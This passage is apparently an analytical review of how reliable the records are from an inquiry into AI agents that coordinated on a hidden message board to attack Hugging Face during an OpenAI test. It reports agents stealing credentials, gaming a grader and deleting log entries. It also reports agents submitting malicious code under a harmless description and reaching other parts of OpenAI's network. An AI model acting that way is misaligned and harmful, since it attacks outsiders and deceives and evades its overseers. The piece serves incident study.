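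Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for attempts to edit or delete messages and found several, none of them successful. They think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board, partly because the agents had little reason to, but they could not exclude it. Their search covered only the period up to 13 July. Transcripts from 19 July fell outside the agreed dates, so the investigators had none that could show an agent deleting messages that day. An outside checkpoint from 14 July would have shown whether earlier entries were changed after that date.

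The transcripts were better protected against later editing. Many agents wanted to remove old entries that might count against them with the grader, and some edited or deleted the log files they could reach. These changes did not affect the transcripts the investigators read, because OpenAI's systems recorded those separately. The investigators found no agent that had rewritten its transcript, but again they could not rule it out, especially after 13 July.

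Accidents did more damage to the records. When an agent's container reset, the agent lost the most recent part of its transcript and its memory of that period, but its messages stayed on the board. In one transcript, an agent finds messages under its own name and notes in its reasoning that it does not remember sending them.

### Completeness: tracing 100 messages

The board kept messages that the transcripts had lost, so the investigators could use it as a second record. On the third visit, they drew 100 new messages at random from those posted between 7 and 13 July, leaving out fragments of files. For each message, an AI agent searched every transcript for the tool call that posted it, and tried other methods if the first search failed.

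The search found the exact call for 93 messages. For about six more, it found the likely author but not the call. In three of these cases, the message appeared half an hour to three and a half hours after the author's transcript stopped, and in two, a reset had wiped the call. One message had no identifiable author. The appendix's categories add up to 101, perhaps because a message from an automated script appears in two of them.

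The investigators drew two conclusions. The agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of that activity. A sample of 100 leaves a fair amount of room around both figures:

| Result in the sample | Range for the true share, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Author found for 99 of 100 messages | About 95% to almost 100% |
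| Exact call found for 93 of 100 messages | About 86% to 97% |

The sample alone therefore does not quite support "well over 95%". Just over 90% is a sensible central estimate, but the transcripts could easily be missing a tenth of the activity. These ranges also assume that the AI agent matched every message correctly.

In a separate calculation, the investigators estimated how long each reset had lasted and concluded that agents had lost about 7.5% of their running time after finding the board. They thought this overstated the lost activity and settled on 3–4%, which is consistent with the sample. OpenAI redacted their reasons for the adjustment, so readers cannot check it.

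The sample also contains only messages, so an agent that posted 200 messages was 200 times as likely to appear in it as an agent that posted one, and an agent that only read the board could not appear. OpenAI had found the larger set of transcripts by searching for mentions of the board, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would probably be missing from both datasets.

OpenAI estimated that the copied board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues found this consistent with what they had seen but did not check it carefully. The estimate excludes messages sent by other routes available to the agents, including an outside file-sharing service and datasets on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues' searches of the transcripts suggested that these routes carried only a small minority of the relevant traffic.

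### Custody: OpenAI's dates and search terms

OpenAI held both datasets from the day of the events until the investigators read them. It also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The period begins on the day when, by OpenAI's account, a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, and ends on the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's selection of transcripts improved over the three visits. For the first set, it searched for a list of indicators, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems, and it has still not published part of that list. For the larger set, it took every ExploitGym transcript from the two models, dated 7 to 13 July, that contained the board's location followed by the agents' usual prefix. This search found 1,074 transcripts from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the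 public. The rule is simple enough for an outsider to see what it would miss, and OpenAI could rerun it in front of an auditor.

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. They could do little to test this, because an entry that OpenAI had removed before they arrived would look much like one lost in a reset. The message board offers some protection, because removing an agent's whole transcript would have left its messages without an author, and the sample contained only one such message. The board offers much less protection against the removal of a few lines of reasoning.

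The investigators had almost no records from before 7 July. Agents had used an earlier message board in Artifactory, but OpenAI moved to a fresh installation on 6 July, which it says erased all the messages. The investigators saw one transcript from before that date and accepted OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. OpenAI says in its own report that it preserved the old installation's storage on 5 July, so some of the earlier messages may still exist, although the investigators did not see any.

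### Access: what six days on site allowed

The investigators had better access than most outsiders get. They read the agents' raw reasoning and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask staff for each dataset. They also had no access to the internal research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either.

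The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these in the time available, so the investigators estimated them. Agents often came across the real time, for example in a web server's reply. The investigators used these moments as fixed points and spaced the actions evenly between them. To test the method, they hid one known time and predicted it from the others, about 139,000 times. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes.

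These results overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to come in clusters, and times within a cluster are easy to predict. The worst error was about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to show that agents turned to Hugging Face in large numbers on the morning of 11 July, but they are weaker evidence of which of two agents made a discovery first if the discoveries were minutes apart.

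The investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand. One of the analysis agents had left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. For example, one failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description.

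GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Hugging Face had analysed its own logs with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, after the safety filters on commercial models blocked its requests. Running a model like GLM-5.2 on a sample of OpenAI's transcripts would have been a useful check on Sol's work.

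OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The private version had more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. The investigators worked on site, and after leaving they could no longer tell which agent had written one of their quotations, or confirm whether another agent had carried out an experiment it had agreed to.

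### Which findings are firm?

The findings vary a good deal in how well the records support them.

| Finding or question | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents shared stolen credentials and tools on the board and used them against Hugging Face | The board, the transcripts and Hugging Face's own logs | Established |
| Agents from two OpenAI models carried out all or nearly all of the attack | Transcripts that account for almost every sampled message | Established, though a few agents from other models may have joined in |
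| About 700 agents took part | An AI model's labels, partly checked by hand | Probable |
| Most wanted to learn how the grader worked | An AI model's reading of 100 agents' reasoning | Probable |
| No agent warned a human | An AI search of all the transcripts, which found three to six agents that considered it | Probable |
| Nobody altered the board before OpenAI copied it | No successful attempt up to 13 July | Probable |
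| What agents did with the administrator access they gained on 13 July | Almost none | Not tested |
| Whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances | Would require experiments with the internal model | Not testable on this evidence |

The best-supported findings rest on records from more than one source. Those marked "probable" mostly depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of nearly complete records, so better checking could settle some of them without new data. The last two questions are, in Zhao's terms, undecidable on these records, so rereading the records would not answer them.

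### Three accounts of one attack

Hugging Face had to investigate from outside OpenAI. Its first disclosure drew on a log of more than 17,000 events. Its later timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs that agents had left on a hacked outside server, and matched them with its own platform's logs. OpenAI controlled neither source, so the timeline is the closest thing to an independent record of the attack. It includes only the actions that Hugging Face recovered. It also describes the attacker as a single agent, because Hugging Face could not see the message board inside OpenAI.

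The two companies first linked their records on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face about Hugging Face credentials it had found among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Several matching details found separately by two companies are much stronger evidence than either company's log alone.

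The accounts differ on the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs, so most had both aims. Understanding the grader was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or other runs for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only their actions. But they used an AI model to assign the motives and did not have time to check its work carefully. The motive matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop an agent that wants to fool the grader.

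The accounts also differ on smaller points. OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while the investigators describe two working ones. The figures may refer to different stages of the same search.

OpenAI was slower than Hugging Face to publish details. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's brief update in late July. By 26 August, OpenAI had published a 37-page report and the investigators a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

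### How independent was the inquiry?

Critics doubt that an inquiry on these terms could be independent. Ottenheimer's blog post pointed out that OpenAI picked transcripts for the first two visits, and Fortune noted that OpenAI had limited the dates. OpenAI also agreed to only seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. The questions left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended and how good OpenAI's own investigation was.

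These omissions matter because OpenAI had received warnings. OpenAI says an internal team noticed agents using a message board in May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The investigators were not free to examine whether that decision was reasonable, which is among the most important questions about the incident. OpenAI hired outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but they were assisting its lawyers.

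The investigators also acknowledge that pressure from their own position affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the three knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

The investigators nonetheless stand by their conclusions on the seven questions. They took no payment apart from the credits, and the agreement let them publish the scope and terms of their work. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the text points out. OpenAI originally planned one two-day visit. After the investigators' drafts described the gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and gave them more than a thousand further transcripts. The investigators regard this as an excellent precedent.

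Their reply is fairly convincing on the questions they were allowed to ask. Their sampling first showed that OpenAI's initial selection had missed most of the attack, and their report differs from OpenAI's on the agents' motives and the falsified tool calls. Their reply does not answer the complaint about scope, because careful work on seven questions cannot make up for the ones that OpenAI excluded. The transcripts from 14 to 19 July would be a good starting point for a wider inquiry, because they could show how agents got further into OpenAI's own systems and whether any of them changed the message board before OpenAI copied it.
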